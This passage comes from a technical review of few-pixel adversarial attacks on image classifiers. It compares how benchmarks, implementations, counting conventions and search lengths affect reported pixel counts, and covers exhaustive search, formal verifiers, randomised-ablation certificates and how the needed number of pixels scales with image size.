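- **The network.** Every other attack in the table flipped at least 99.99% of images on the same network, most of them with very few changes.
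- **Too few steps.** SparseFool gave the same results with a limit of 100 steps as with 1,000, so it must have stopped for another reason.

The remaining explanation is the software and its settings. Croce and Hein wrote their own version of SparseFool, while Cinà and colleagues used existing code with default settings. That code wasn't entirely broken, because the median was only 69 values on one of their ten CIFAR-10 networks, but it was above 3,000 or infinite on the other nine.

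The figure of 3,072 may come from how SparseFool fails. If the image can't reach the attack's flat approximation of the boundary within the valid range, the attack runs through its whole list of values and changes them all. At least 650 of the 10,000 images on the standard network must have had all 3,072 values changed, or the median would be lower. A wrong pixel range, or a setting that aims too far past the boundary, could cause this, but neither study tested these possibilities.

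The 56.56% success rate can't measure the classifier's robustness. An attacker who may change every pixel can replace the frog with a photograph of a cat, so any attack without a pixel limit should reach 100%, and a lower rate shows a weakness in the attack.

### Different code for the same attack

To test how much such differences matter, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) ran 102 implementations of 20 gradient attacks with default settings in *AttackBench*. They allowed each at most 2,000 passes through the network per image, counting forward and backward passes separately. The benchmark keeps the best altered image each attack finds, since many implementations return only the last one.

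They score an attack by the area under its curve of robust accuracy against budget. For each image, they also take the smallest change that any attack found, which gives the curve of an imaginary best attack. Let $\rho$ be the network's accuracy before the attack, $K$ the smallest budget at which the best attack flips everything, $A$ the area under the tested attack's curve up to $K$, and $A^*$ the area under the best attack's curve. The score is

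$$\frac{\rho K-A}{\rho K-A^*}.$$

For pixel or feature counts, the area is the mean count, with anything above $K$ counted as $K$. Suppose a network labels every image correctly, $K$ is 20, the best attack's mean is 5 and another attack's is 8. The other attack scores (20 − 8)/(20 − 5), or 80%, even though it needs 60% more changes on average than the best one.

The next table gives the scores for attacks that minimise the L0 norm. The last column shows one of the five CIFAR-10 networks separately.

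| Attack | Mean of five CIFAR-10 networks | Mean of four ImageNet networks | One CIFAR-10 network |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ-zero | 98.4% | 99.8% | 99.2% |
| FMN | 85.3% | 87.5% | 83.4% |
| VFGA | 80.2% | 71.2% | 74.2% |
| PGD0 | 66.7% | 39.2% | 42.7% |
| PDPGD | 39.3% | 53.6% | 11.4% |

σ-zero's score near 100% means that it nearly always found the smallest change among these five attacks. It doesn't show that σ-zero is close to the true minimum, because the benchmark covers only gradient attacks and leaves out random searches such as Sparse-RS. Three of the researchers behind the benchmark also worked on σ-zero, though the code is public and anyone can check the ranking.

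The largest differences between implementations were in attacks that minimise other norms. APGD, a version of projected gradient descent, scored 90.9% for L1 changes on CIFAR-10 with its original code and about 26% with the version in ART, a popular library. ART's version restarts five times by default instead of once, which uses up the passes before the attack has tried small budgets. On ImageNet, the original code scored 36.2% for L2 changes, while another library's version, which uses a different loss function by default, scored 95.9%.

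Cinà, Rony and colleagues also found bugs. The original BB code crashes unless every image in a batch has a misclassified starting point, and one library's version of FMN for the L0 norm crashes while restoring values. But two working versions of FMN for the L0 norm, the original and one from a different library, gave similar results. SparseFool isn't in the L0 ranking, but the gaps between versions of APGD make it more believable that software explains SparseFool's 3,072.

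### How much searching is enough

The count depends on how long the attack runs, even with the same code. The next table shows median feature counts from the σ-zero paper for 1,000 ImageNet images on a standard ResNet-18 and a defended transformer.

| Attack | Standard, 100 steps | Standard, 1,000 steps | Defended, 100 steps | Defended, 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ-zero | 10 | 5 | 32 | 23 |
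| BB, given a starting image | 10 | 7 | 32 | 31 |
| FMN | 14 | 12 | None | 58 |
| VFGA | 14 | 14 | 66.5 | 66 |
| EAD | 484 | 460 | 808 | 572 |

σ-zero and BB were tied on both networks after 100 steps, and σ-zero was ahead on both after 1,000. Of the ten CIFAR-10 networks, BB had the lower median on five after 100 steps and σ-zero on four, with one tie. After 1,000 steps, σ-zero had the lower median on all ten. It also took only about 1 second per image on the standard ImageNet network, compared with nearly 4 minutes for BB.

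More searching can also move Sparse-RS ahead of σ-zero. When each attack could change at most 24 values, σ-zero fooled the defended CIFAR-10 network from the earlier table on 77.1% of images after 1,000 steps, and Sparse-RS fooled it on 72.5% after 2,000 queries. With five times as many steps and queries, σ-zero reached 80.9% and Sparse-RS reached 82.9%.

The most extreme case is PDPGD on the standard CIFAR-10 network, where the median number of changed values fell from 3,057 after 100 steps to 27 after 1,000. After 100 steps, the attack had barely begun to remove changes.

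An attack's count can stop falling well above the minimum. VFGA's median on the standard ImageNet network was 14 after both the short and the long run, although five changes were enough for half the images.

### Pixels or single values

Some disagreements arise only because some researchers count pixels and others count the individual colour values within them. Each pixel in a colour image has three values, so the fewest values that must change to flip the label is at most three times the fewest pixels. The same limit holds for the medians.

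CornerSearch's median of 2 pixels on CIFAR-10 corresponds to a median of at most 6 values on that network, because each pixel has three color values. σ-zero's median of 5 values on another standard network is within that limit, so the two networks may be about equally easy to fool even though 5 is more than twice 2.

### Whether failures count

Croce and Hein report finite means even for attacks that failed on some images, so those means must exclude the failures. Failing on the hardest images can therefore lower an attack's mean. On MNIST, Pointwise has a mean of 8.82 pixels and CornerSearch 9.21, but Pointwise failed on 7.65% of images and CornerSearch on only 2.62%. If each failure counted as 51 pixels, one more than CornerSearch's limit, CornerSearch would have the lower mean, at about 10.3 pixels compared with 12.0 for Pointwise.

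The median changes less. If an attack flips a share $s$ of the images and each failure counts as infinity, the median over all images is the $0.5/s$ quantile of the pixel counts from its successes. On MNIST, $s$ is 0.879 for the Carlini-Wagner attack, so the median over all images is the 57th percentile of the successes rather than the 50th. For CornerSearch, it is the 51st.

### Images that were wrong from the start

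A study distorts its results more when it gives a count of zero to images that the network misclassified before the attack, as the σ-zero paper does. Two of its defended ImageNet networks misclassified at least half the images before any attack, so their median is 0 under every attack.

Suppose the network misclassifies a share $e$ of the images before the attack, and let $G(t)$ be the share of correctly classified images that flip with at most $t$ changes. The share of all images with a count of at most $t$ is then

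$$e+(1-e)\,G(t).$$

The reported median is the value of $t$ at which this reaches one half. Solving for $G(t)$ gives

$$G(t)=\frac{0.5-e}{1-e}.$$

The reported median is the 44th percentile of the images that the network classified correctly when the error rate is 10%, and the 29th when it is 30%.

σ-zero's lowest nonzero median on a defended ImageNet network is 3 values. That network has a listed accuracy of 62.56%, so its error rate is 0.3744 and the formula gives 0.1256/0.6256, or about 0.20. Changing three values is therefore enough to flip only about a fifth of the images that the network classifies correctly.

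Even that may be too generous, because the listed accuracies look unreliable. The two networks with a median of 0 are listed at 55.62% and 64.02%, but their accuracy on the 1,000 test images can't have been above 50%. Random sampling variation can't plausibly explain the second network's gap of at least 14 percentage points.

An image that the network misclassified before the attack counts as a success at every budget, so the network's error rate can't exceed the success rate of the weakest attack. On the network with a median of 3, EAD succeeded on 46.8% of images with a budget of 24 values. If the error rate were that high, 3 would be only the 6th percentile for images the network originally classified correctly.

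The same calculation for all four ImageNet networks with a nonzero median gives these ranges.

| Network | Reported median | Listed accuracy | Percentile if the accuracy is right | Lowest possible percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-18 | 5 | 76.52% | 35th | 23rd |
| Defended | 3 | 62.56% | 20th | 6th |
| Defended | 13 | 76.86% | 35th | 32nd |
| Defended transformer | 23 | 72.34% | 31st | 26th |

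The median for correctly classified images is the budget at which the success rate over all images reaches $(1+e)/2$, where $e$ is the model's error rate before the attack. For the transformer, the required success rate is 63.8% if its listed accuracy is right. σ-zero reached 50.7% with 24 values and 65.1% with 50, so the median is probably just under 50 values, about twice the reported 23.

For the network with a reported median of 3, the required success rate is between 68.7% and 73.4%. σ-zero reached 76.9% with 24 values, so the median is between 3 and 24. It is therefore impossible to tell whether this network is easier to fool than the standard ResNet-18, as their reported medians of 3 and 5 suggest.

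### Rules for reading a published count

1. Find out whether the count is in pixels or single values, because for colour images the two can differ by a factor of three.
2. Look at the success rate next to the count. If the attack had no limit and still failed on some images, suspect the attack or its code before crediting the network.
3. Distrust a sparse attack that changes most of the image, especially if another attack needs only a few changes on the same network.
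4. Check the network's accuracy before the attack. If misclassified images count as zero, use the quantile formula before comparing networks, particularly on ImageNet.
5. Compare results at two different numbers of steps. If the count is still falling, it is too high, but a stable count may be too high as well.
6. Judge a defence by the lowest robust accuracy that any attack achieved, and include at least one attack that doesn't use gradients.
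7. When several attacks have run on the same network and images, take the smallest count for each image before computing the median. If only the medians are available, use the lowest one, provided that all of them cover the same images and use the same units.

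## Counts settled by exhaustive search and proof

Proving that an image's minimum is exactly seven pixels requires finding a seven-pixel change that flips the classifier and ruling out every change of six pixels or fewer. Only a one-pixel flip settles the count by itself, because no smaller change exists.

### Trying every change

An ordinary image file stores each channel as one of 256 levels, so the number of possible changes is finite. A greyscale pixel can take 255 new values and a colour pixel 256³ − 1, or about 16.8 million. If an image has $n$ pixels and each can take $v$ new values, there are

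$$\binom{n}{k}\,v^k$$

ways to change exactly $k$ of them. The last column of the table allows only the eight corner colours that CornerSearch uses.

| Pixels changed | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | CIFAR-10, corner colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 199,920 | 17 billion | 842 billion | 8,192 |
| 2 | 20 billion | 1.5 × 10²⁰ | 3.5 × 10²³ | 34 million |
| 3 | 1.3 × 10¹⁵ | 8.4 × 10²⁹ | 9.9 × 10³⁴ | 91 billion |

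At 10,000 images per second, trying every one-pixel change would take 20 seconds for a digit, 20 days for a CIFAR-10 image and 2.7 years for an ImageNet photograph. Trying every two-pixel change to the CIFAR-10 image would take about 470 million years.

Testing only corner colours cuts the two-pixel search to an hour, but failing to find a flip this way doesn't prove that none exists. The most damaging colour is always a corner for a linear classifier, but a neural network's margin can fall below zero at an intermediate shade and rise above it again before the pixel reaches black or white.

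### Solving for the pixel's value

Gopinath, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Symbolic Execution for Deep Neural Networks*, avoided trying the shades one by one. Their tool, DeepCheck, relies on the fact that a ReLU unit is on for positive inputs and off for negative ones. As long as no unit switches, the class scores are linear functions of the pixels. For each pixel, DeepCheck does the following:

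1. Run the original image and record which units are on.
2. Treat the pixel's value as an unknown, $p$, and keep all other pixels fixed.
3. Ask a constraint solver for a valid $p$ that makes another class win without switching any unit.

Suppose one unit stays on only while the pixel value $p$ is below 0.6, and the margin in that range is $1-2p$. Any value between 0.5 and 0.6 then flips the label. If the margin were $1.5-2p$, a flip would need $p$ above 0.75, which is outside that range, so the solver would find no solution. But once $p$ passes 0.6, the unit switches off and the margin follows a different line, which might still fall below zero. DeepCheck can therefore miss one-pixel flips, although those it finds are real.

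Gopinath and colleagues tested all 784 pixels in each of ten MNIST training images, one per digit. Every image had at least one pixel that could flip the label, so the minimum change is exactly one pixel for all ten. The number of such pixels ranged from 1 to 47, and five images had three or fewer.

This classifier was very weak, with three hidden layers of ten units and 92% accuracy, so the result provides little evidence about better ones.

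For two-pixel changes, the researchers tested only the 741 pairs formed from each image's 39 most important pixels, about 0.24% of all possible pairs. Between 48 and 651 of these pairs flipped the label, including 10 to 186 in which neither pixel could flip it alone.

### Proving that no small change works

A verifier calculates a lower bound on the margin across all allowed changes. If that bound is positive, no allowed change can flip the label. The calculation covers every shade between black and white, including shades that an image file cannot store exactly.

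When the margin is linear, it is easy to compute how far changing $k$ pixels can lower it. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of $\ell_0$ Attacks*, find the most that each pixel could lower the margin, adding up its colour channels, and then sum the $k$ largest amounts. Suppose a digit's margin is 3.0, four pixels could lower it by 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.4, and each of the other 780 could lower it by 0.1. Changing three pixels can lower the margin by at most 2.2, so it stays at 0.8 or above. A verifier that let all 784 pixels change would have to allow for a loss of 80.6, so it could not prove that the label stays the same.

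A neural network isn't linear, so the verifier encloses each ReLU unit between straight lines that hold for every allowed change. The resulting bound is valid but often far too low. Using this method alone with a budget of one pixel, Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen proved the safety of 94 of the 97 images that were truly safe on a fully connected MNIST network, 36 of 95 on a small convolutional one, and none of 61 on their CIFAR-10 network.

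Verifiers therefore split the problem into smaller ones. Shapira, Avneri and Drachsler-Cohen (2023), in *Deep Learning Robustness Verification for Few-Pixel Attacks*, introduced a verifier called Calzone, which works with groups of pixels:

1. Choose groups larger than $k$ so that every set of $k$ pixels lies inside at least one group.
2. For each group, try to prove that the label survives any change to the whole group. A success clears every set of $k$ pixels inside it.
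3. Cover each group that fails with smaller groups in the same way.
4. If a group of only $k$ pixels still fails, give it to an exact solver, which either finds a flip or proves that there is none.

For example, the groups ABC, ABD and BCD cover all six pairs of the pixels A, B, C and D, so three proofs can replace six. The saving is much greater in a real image, where a group of 50 pixels contains 2.1 million sets of five pixels. But an MNIST digit has 2.4 trillion such sets, and covering them all would still take at least 1.15 million groups of 50.

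Calzone handles up to five pixels, usually within minutes, though the hardest cases take hours. The exact solver alone fails to scale even at three pixels. *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* (Shapira, Wiesel and colleagues, 2024) extended the method with CoVerD, which mixes groups of different sizes and predicts which covering will be quickest to check. CoVerD completed some six-pixel proofs within 42 minutes.

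Both verifiers check a stronger condition than necessary, because they let every pixel in a group change at once. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen let only $k$ of them change, by summing the $k$ largest effects. On CoVerD's hardest benchmarks, this made the proofs 1.24 to 7.07 times as fast, with a five-hour limit per image and eight GPUs.

FocusBranch, by Deng and colleagues, can also split the problem by fixing one changed pixel and letting the other $k-1$ lie anywhere. If the label cannot change, no flip of up to $k$ pixels can include that pixel. If this rules out 700 of a digit's 784 pixels, any remaining flip must lie within the other 84, so the verifier has 3,486 pairs to examine next instead of 306,936. FocusBranch tests samples of each kind of subproblem to predict which way of splitting will be faster.

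Deng and colleagues compared the verifiers at five pixels with a limit of 30 minutes per image. Of 740 cases with no known flip, FocusBranch proved 641 safe, Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen's version of CoVerD proved 375, and the original CoVerD proved 100.

### Where the upper and lower bounds meet

Deng and colleagues ran the σ-zero attack on the greyscale networks before attempting any proofs, to find images whose classification it could flip. Together, the attack and the proofs give lower and upper limits on the number of images that withstand every possible change.

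The next table does this for six networks, with 100 test images each. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen report the one-pixel figures, which are exact results from Calzone. The two papers have matching counts of correctly classified images, so they almost certainly used the same networks and images. Fashion-MNIST contains pictures of clothing in the same format as MNIST. "PGD" marks networks trained on images altered by the dense PGD attack.

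| Network | Correct before attack | Safe at 1 pixel | 3 pixels | 4 pixels | 5 pixels | 6 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected, PGD | 99 | 97 | 91 | 81–82 | 47–68 | 13–59 |
| MNIST, small convolutional | 98 | 95 | 87 | 81 | 69–73 | 49–64 |
| MNIST, small convolutional, PGD | 94 | 93 | 84 | 74 | 67 | 55–62 |
| MNIST, medium convolutional, PGD | 99 | 94 | 90 | 85 | 72–76 | 41–68 |
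| Fashion-MNIST, small convolutional, PGD | 83 | 75 | 66 | 58 | 34–49 | 18–45 |
| Fashion-MNIST, medium convolutional, PGD | 86 | 83 | 68 | 54–60 | 32–54 | 4–47 |

A single number means that the lower and upper bounds are equal. On the small PGD-trained MNIST network, they are equal at every tested budget up to five pixels. For ten of its 94 images, no three-pixel change flips the classification but a known four-pixel change does, so their minimum is exactly four. By the same reasoning, seven images need exactly five pixels and five need exactly six. At least 55 need seven or more, so the true median is at least seven.

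For the small convolutional network without PGD training, the median number of pixels that must change is at least 6.5. CornerSearch's median of 7 came from a different MNIST classifier, but these proofs make it plausible that 7 is close to the true median for that classifier too.

The proofs also show that σ-zero can be very accurate on small greyscale networks. Deng and colleagues tested twelve such networks, including five trained to resist changes to a few pixels. On eleven of the twelve, they proved that changing up to three pixels could not flip any image without a known flip, so the attack had missed nothing. They got the same result on seven of the eleven networks tested at four pixels, but on only one at five pixels and none at six. In the remaining cases, either the attack missed a flip or the verifier ran out of time, and the published totals don't distinguish the two.

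These proofs were often quick. With four GPUs, the average successful proof on the small PGD-trained MNIST network took 9 seconds at three pixels and 131 seconds at six.

On CIFAR-10, the evidence comes from one small PGD-trained network. It classified 70 of the first 100 test images correctly, and 61 of those withstood every one-pixel change. The other nine, or 13% of the 70, can therefore be flipped by changing a single pixel. Su and colleagues' one-pixel attack flipped a larger share, but their networks had no defence.

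Deng and colleagues tested only ten CIFAR-10 images at three pixels. The network classified nine correctly. Of those nine, four had known flips, four were proved safe, and one remained undecided. The successful proofs took about five minutes on average.

None of these studies tested an ImageNet classifier. Deng and colleagues' largest network was an MNIST classifier with 34,688 neurons, for which three-pixel proofs took 13 minutes on average. For ordinary ImageNet classifiers, the counts above one in the earlier sections remain upper bounds because no comparable proofs rule out smaller counts.

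### Certificates from random votes

Another approach is to build a classifier that is easier to prove things about. In randomised ablation, which Levine and Feizi proposed in 2020, a network labels many copies of the image, each with all but a few randomly chosen pixels blanked out. The most common label is the classifier's prediction.

An attacker who changes a few pixels can't affect the copies that have blanked them all out. Let the image have $n$ pixels, let each copy keep $m$ of them, and let the attacker change $k$. The guarantee follows in four steps:

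1. There are $\binom{n}{m}$ ways to choose which pixels to keep, and $\binom{n-k}{m}$ of them avoid every changed pixel. Those copies look the same as before, so their votes can't change.
2. The share of votes that the attacker can alter is therefore at most

$$\Delta=1-\frac{\binom{n-k}{m}}{\binom{n}{m}}.$$

3. In the worst case, the winning label loses all of these votes and one rival gains them. The winner's lead shrinks by at most $2\Delta$, so a lead larger than that guarantees the label.
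4. If the winner has a share $p$ of the votes, no rival can have more than $1-p$. The lead is then at least $2p-1$, and the label is safe whenever $p>\tfrac{1}{2}+\Delta$.

The classifier can't label every possible copy, so it labels a random sample, and those labels give a lower confidence limit for $p$. The certificate then holds only with a chosen probability, such as 99.9%.

The next table applies the formula to an ImageNet photograph when each copy keeps 5% of its pixels.

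| Pixels changed | Votes the attacker can alter | Votes the winner needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | More than 55.0% |
| 3 | 14.3% | More than 64.3% |
| 5 | 22.6% | More than 72.6% |
| 8 | 33.7% | More than 83.7% |
| 13 | 48.7% | More than 98.7% |
| 14 | 51.2% | Impossible |

Even a unanimous vote can't certify more than 13 pixels at this setting. The limit is also 13 for MNIST and CIFAR-10, because $\Delta$ depends almost entirely on the share of pixels that each copy keeps. Keeping only 1% of a photograph raises the limit to 68 pixels, but the network then receives less of the image and its votes become more divided. The effect would be worse for a digit, since 1% of it is only about eight pixels.

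Deng and colleagues describe these certificates as strong but computationally demanding, since each prediction requires many runs of the network. The certificates can also be loose, because the proof assumes that every vote the attacker can affect goes to the same rival label, whereas many of the affected copies would probably keep their original label.

A certificate applies only to the voting classifier. Even if the vote is provably safe against eight changed pixels, an ordinary ResNet may mislabel the same photograph after three. The network that produces the votes may also do so if it is given the whole image. The certified count is therefore not a lower bound for the attack results on ordinary networks. Finding a matching upper bound would require attacking the voting classifier itself.

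## How the needed share of pixels changes with input size

In measured results, flipping a label takes more pixels on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, but a smaller share of the image. An ImageNet photograph, at the size most classifiers receive, has 49 times as many pixels as a CIFAR-10 image, while the number that must change grows by less than 49 times.

A scaling exponent expresses this as one number. Suppose the pixel count grows as the input size to the power $a$. A count of $k_C$ on CIFAR-10 and $k_I$ on ImageNet then gives

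$$a=\frac{\ln(k_I/k_C)}{\ln 49}.$$

If the number of pixels that must change grows as a power of the total number of pixels in the image, an exponent of 1 means the needed share stays constant, and an exponent of 0 means the count does. Between 0 and 1, the count rises with image size while the share falls.

The table pairs results from the same attack on both datasets. All values are medians except those in the last row, which gives the pixel budget at which the attack fails on 5.7% of images.

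| Attack | Networks | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Share of the image | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CornerSearch | Network in Network, ResNet-50 (nine classes) | 2 | 50 | 0.20% → 0.10% | 0.83 |
| SparseFool | Network in Network, ResNet-50 (nine classes) | 12 | 101 | 1.17% → 0.20% | 0.55 |
| SparseFool | VGG-19, VGG-16 | 11 | 90 | 1.07% → 0.18% | 0.54 |
| SparseFool | ResNet-18, ResNet-101 | 13 | 115 | 1.27% → 0.23% | 0.56 |
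| SparseEvo | ResNet-18, ResNet-50 | 5 | 40 | 0.5% → 0.08% | 0.53 |
| Pointwise | ResNet-18, ResNet-50 | 8 | 60 | 0.8% → 0.12% | 0.52 |
| Sparse-AutoAttack | ResNet-18, ResNet-50 | 5 | about 38 | 0.49% → 0.08% | 0.52 |

Six of the seven exponents lie between 0.52 and 0.56, although the pixel counts vary widely between attacks. The exponent depends only on the ratio of an attack's counts on the two datasets, so an attack that changes three times as many pixels as necessary on both still gives the right exponent.

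CornerSearch probably overestimates the number of pixels needed by a larger factor on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. Its median of 2 on CIFAR-10 could only fall to 1, but its median of 50 on ImageNet could be far too high, since Sparse-RS flipped nearly all images with that many pixels on a ResNet-50 with all 1,000 classes. The means from Croce and Hein also grow faster for CornerSearch than for SparseFool. From CIFAR-10 to ImageNet, CornerSearch's mean rises from 2.75 pixels to 106.7, an exponent of 0.94, and SparseFool's rises from 16.1 to 143.2, an exponent of 0.56.

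ATOS also falls outside the cluster, with an exponent of 0.72. It changed 6 pixels on a small CIFAR-10 network and 98 on a ResNet-152, but results from other attacks suggest that 98 is well above the minimum.

### Matching the budgets

The last row of the table needs an interpolation, because Yan and Lau tested only a few budgets in *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*. On their standard CIFAR-10 network, 5.7% of images survived sparse-AutoAttack at 5 pixels. On the standard ImageNet network, 17.6% survived at 20 pixels and 2.6% at 50. If each extra pixel removes the same proportion of the surviving images, the matching budget is

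$$k=20+30\times\frac{\ln(17.6/5.7)}{\ln(17.6/2.6)}\approx 38.$$

If the curve instead falls steeply at first and then flattens, the budget could be closer to 34. The exponent is about 0.5 either way. Counting only images the networks classified correctly before the attack would raise the budget to about 41 and the exponent to 0.54, assuming accuracies of 94% and 76%.

The same method works at other survival rates.

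| Images surviving | CIFAR-10 budget | ImageNet budget | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17.6% | 3.2 | 20 | 0.47 |
| 5.7% | 5 | 38 | 0.52 |
| 2.6% | 6.0 | 50 | 0.54 |
| 0.3% | 8.8 | 100 | 0.62 |

The exponent seems to be higher for images that are harder to flip. I don't put much weight on the bottom row, since 0.3% of the ImageNet test is three images. A search of fixed length may also do worse on ImageNet, where there are 49 times as many positions to try.

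Some images flip when only one pixel changes. Morshed and colleagues argue that these flips are easier in low-resolution images, where each pixel carries more of the content. Su and colleagues provide weak support for this, since one pixel flipped a smaller share of images on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. If the number of pixels needed had risen sevenfold for every image, no ImageNet image would have flipped with one pixel, so a single exponent can't describe the easiest images.

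### Why σ-zero's medians look flat

The σ-zero attack had a median of 5 on both its standard CIFAR-10 network and its standard ImageNet network. Taken at face value, this gives an exponent of 0.

The two medians aren't comparable, because both include images that the network had already misclassified, which count as zeros. Among the images it classified correctly, the CIFAR-10 figure is the 47th percentile and the ImageNet figure is at most the 35th. Both medians also count features rather than pixels, and the number of features changed per pixel may differ between the datasets.

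Yan and Lau's results suggest how much the pixel count depends on the percentile reported. Suppose their ResNet-50 labels 76% of images correctly before the attack, and the share still labeled correctly falls by the same proportion with each pixel changed, reaching 17.6% at 20 pixels. The 35th percentile would then be about 6 pixels and the median between 9 and 10. Another ImageNet network's 35th percentile, 5 values, is not far from the first estimate, so σ-zero's flat medians are compatible with a count that rises with input size.

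### Where a square root could come from

An exponent of one half means the count grows as the square root of the input size. A simple argument gives the same growth rate. Let $d$ be the number of input values and $m$ the margin, and suppose a typical entry of the margin's gradient has size $c/\sqrt d$, where $c$ doesn't depend on image size.

1. A change across the full range, from 0 to 1 or back, moves the margin by about $c/\sqrt d$.
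2. If the effects add up, $k$ such changes in the most damaging directions move it by about $kc/\sqrt d$.
3. The label flips when this reaches $m$, which requires $k\approx m\sqrt d/c$.
4. The needed share is $k/d\approx m/(c\sqrt d)$.

The argument predicts that the number of pixels that must change grows in proportion to the image's width, which is the square root of its pixel count for a square image. CIFAR-10 images are 32 pixels wide and ImageNet images are 224, so from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet the number should rise sevenfold and the share should fall to a seventh. Five pixels on CIFAR-10 would become 35 on ImageNet, close to the interpolated 34 to 38.

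The assumption about the gradient comes from *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018). When a single unit multiplies $d$ inputs by random weights and adds up the results, positive and negative terms partly cancel, so the sum grows as $\sqrt d$ instead of $d$. Networks are therefore usually initialized with weights of around $1/\sqrt d$, which keeps the output at the same scale whatever the number of inputs. An attacker can choose the direction of each input change so that the effects add up instead of cancelling.

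Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove that, before training starts, gradient entries shrink as $1/\sqrt d$ in a wide class of ReLU networks, including convolutional ones. Their proof doesn't cover residual networks such as ResNet, which appear in most of the pairs in the first table.

The argument also treats every gradient entry as typical, but an attack picks the largest. If the entries follow a bell curve, the top 5 of 1,024 average about 2.9 standard deviations, and the top 38 of 50,176 average about 3.4. Because the larger image has more extreme entries, the number of pixels needed should rise by a factor of about 6 instead of 7, which lowers the exponent to 0.46.

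A more serious problem is that gradients predict the effects of full-range changes badly. Yan and Lau compared the gradient's prediction for adding a pixel with the true effect, on images that had survived nearly 1,000 steps of a search. Across five ImageNet networks, the correlation was between −0.21 and 0.04. But the true effects were nearly additive, as step 2 requires. The effect of swapping one pixel for another was almost the sum of the effects of adding the new pixel and removing the old one, with correlations of 0.95 to 1.00. So the rule could hold if true single-pixel effects shrink as $1/\sqrt d$, even where the gradient is a poor predictor of each pixel's effect.

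### A square root from geometry

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, reach a square root without looking at the classifier at all. They treat images as points in a cube with $n$ dimensions, one per input value. If a classifier assigns at most half of the cube to a class, then a random image from that class is either misclassified already or flips with at most $k$ changes, with probability at least

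$$1-2U e^{-k^2/n}.$$

Here $U$ measures how tightly the images of the class cluster. It is 1 if they are spread evenly over the whole cube and larger if they are concentrated in part of it. For a probability of one half, the bound gives $k=\sqrt{n\ln(4U)}$ for any classifier. With $U=1$, $k$ is 33 values for MNIST, 65 for CIFAR-10 and 457 for ImageNet.

Real images are spread unevenly across the space of possible images, since neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) estimates how tightly they cluster by fitting a box around all the images of a class and measuring its volume, written as $e^{-\lambda n}$. For photographs of vegetable seeds, $\lambda$ averaged 0.80 at 32 by 32 pixels and 2.91 at 96 by 96.

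If a class is confined to such a box, $U$ is at least $e^{\lambda n}$, so the formula gives a $k$ of at least $\sqrt\lambda\,n$. At 32 by 32 pixels, this is about 89% of the input values. At 96 by 96, it is 1.7 times as many values as the image has, so the bound gives no information. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that the corresponding bound for dense changes fails in the same way. The geometric theorem therefore can't explain the measured exponents, and its square root may agree with them by coincidence.

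### The same images at several sizes

CIFAR-10 and ImageNet differ in much more than image size, so a cleaner test would use the same pictures and vary only the resolution. Two studies did this, both with dense attacks.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels per side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying neighbouring pixels. They trained a separate convolutional network at each size, with the same number of parameters and nearly the same structure. Accuracy didn't depend on the size, but the sum of the absolute gradient entries grew in proportion to $\sqrt d$. The average entry therefore shrank as $1/\sqrt d$, so the assumption behind the square-root rule held after training as well as before.

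The enlarged images contain no new detail, so the researchers repeated the test by shrinking 256 by 256 ImageNet photographs, grouped into 12 classes. They found essentially the same dependence on size.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues shrank large images to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels per side and trained 192 networks, each on a single size. The images showed vegetable seeds, food, or AI-generated scenes, which the networks had to match to one of ten image generators. The researchers measured the mean squared change per input value enough to flip 90% of the correctly classified images. For the most robust networks, this change fell by a factor of about 6 to more than 20 from the smallest size to the largest.

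These figures can be converted roughly into pixel shares. If the margin were linear and every value mattered about equally, only the total amount of change would matter, so changing every value by 0.01 would have about the same effect as changing 1% of the values by the full range. The needed share should therefore fall in proportion to the square root of the mean squared change, by a factor of about 2.4 to 4.5. The images grew 39-fold, so the square-root rule predicts a fall by a factor of 6.2.

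The next table does the same conversion for undefended networks on two of the datasets.

| Network | Food: fall in squared change | Food: implied fall in share | AI images: fall in squared change | AI images: implied fall in share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet | 28-fold | 5.3-fold | 92-fold | 9.6-fold |
| ResNet-50 | 8-fold | 2.8-fold | 132-fold | 11.5-fold |
| EfficientNet | 14-fold | 3.7-fold | 8-fold | 2.9-fold |
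| CLIP-based network | 7-fold | 2.6-fold | 26-fold | 5.1-fold |

The implied exponents run from 0.33 to 0.74. For ResNet-50 alone, the exponent is 0.72 on food and 0.33 on AI images, so the effect of resolution depends heavily on what the network has to recognise. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues suggest that size matters more when a task relies on weak cues, such as the traces an image generator leaves. The CLIP-based network is a special case because it first resizes every image to 224 by 224.

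This conversion estimates the exponent only indirectly. Running a pixel attack such as sparse-AutoAttack on the same photographs at several sizes would measure it directly, but nobody seems to have published such an experiment yet.

### Enlarging an image without adding detail

An artificial case shows why no single exponent has to hold. Suppose a classifier for CIFAR-10 images needs two changed pixels to flip on a given image. Replacing each pixel of that image with a 7 by 7 block of identical pixels enlarges it to 224 by 224, the size of an ImageNet photograph, but adds no information.

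A classifier for the large image can keep one pixel from each block, discard the other 48, and run the small classifier on the pixels it kept. An attacker still needs to change only two of those pixels, so the share falls by a factor of 49 and the exponent is 0.

Another way is to average each block first. Changing one of a block's 49 pixels moves the average by at most 1/49 of the full range, so a full-range change to the average requires changing the whole block. If the small classifier flips only when both pixels change by the full range, the attacker must change all 98 pixels in the two blocks. The share of pixels then stays the same, and the exponent is 1. If smaller changes would flip the classifier, fewer pixels are enough.

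Taking the median of each block gives a stronger guarantee. Changing up to 24 of a block's 49 identical pixels leaves the median unchanged, so the attacker must change at least 25 pixels in each of two blocks, or 50 in total.

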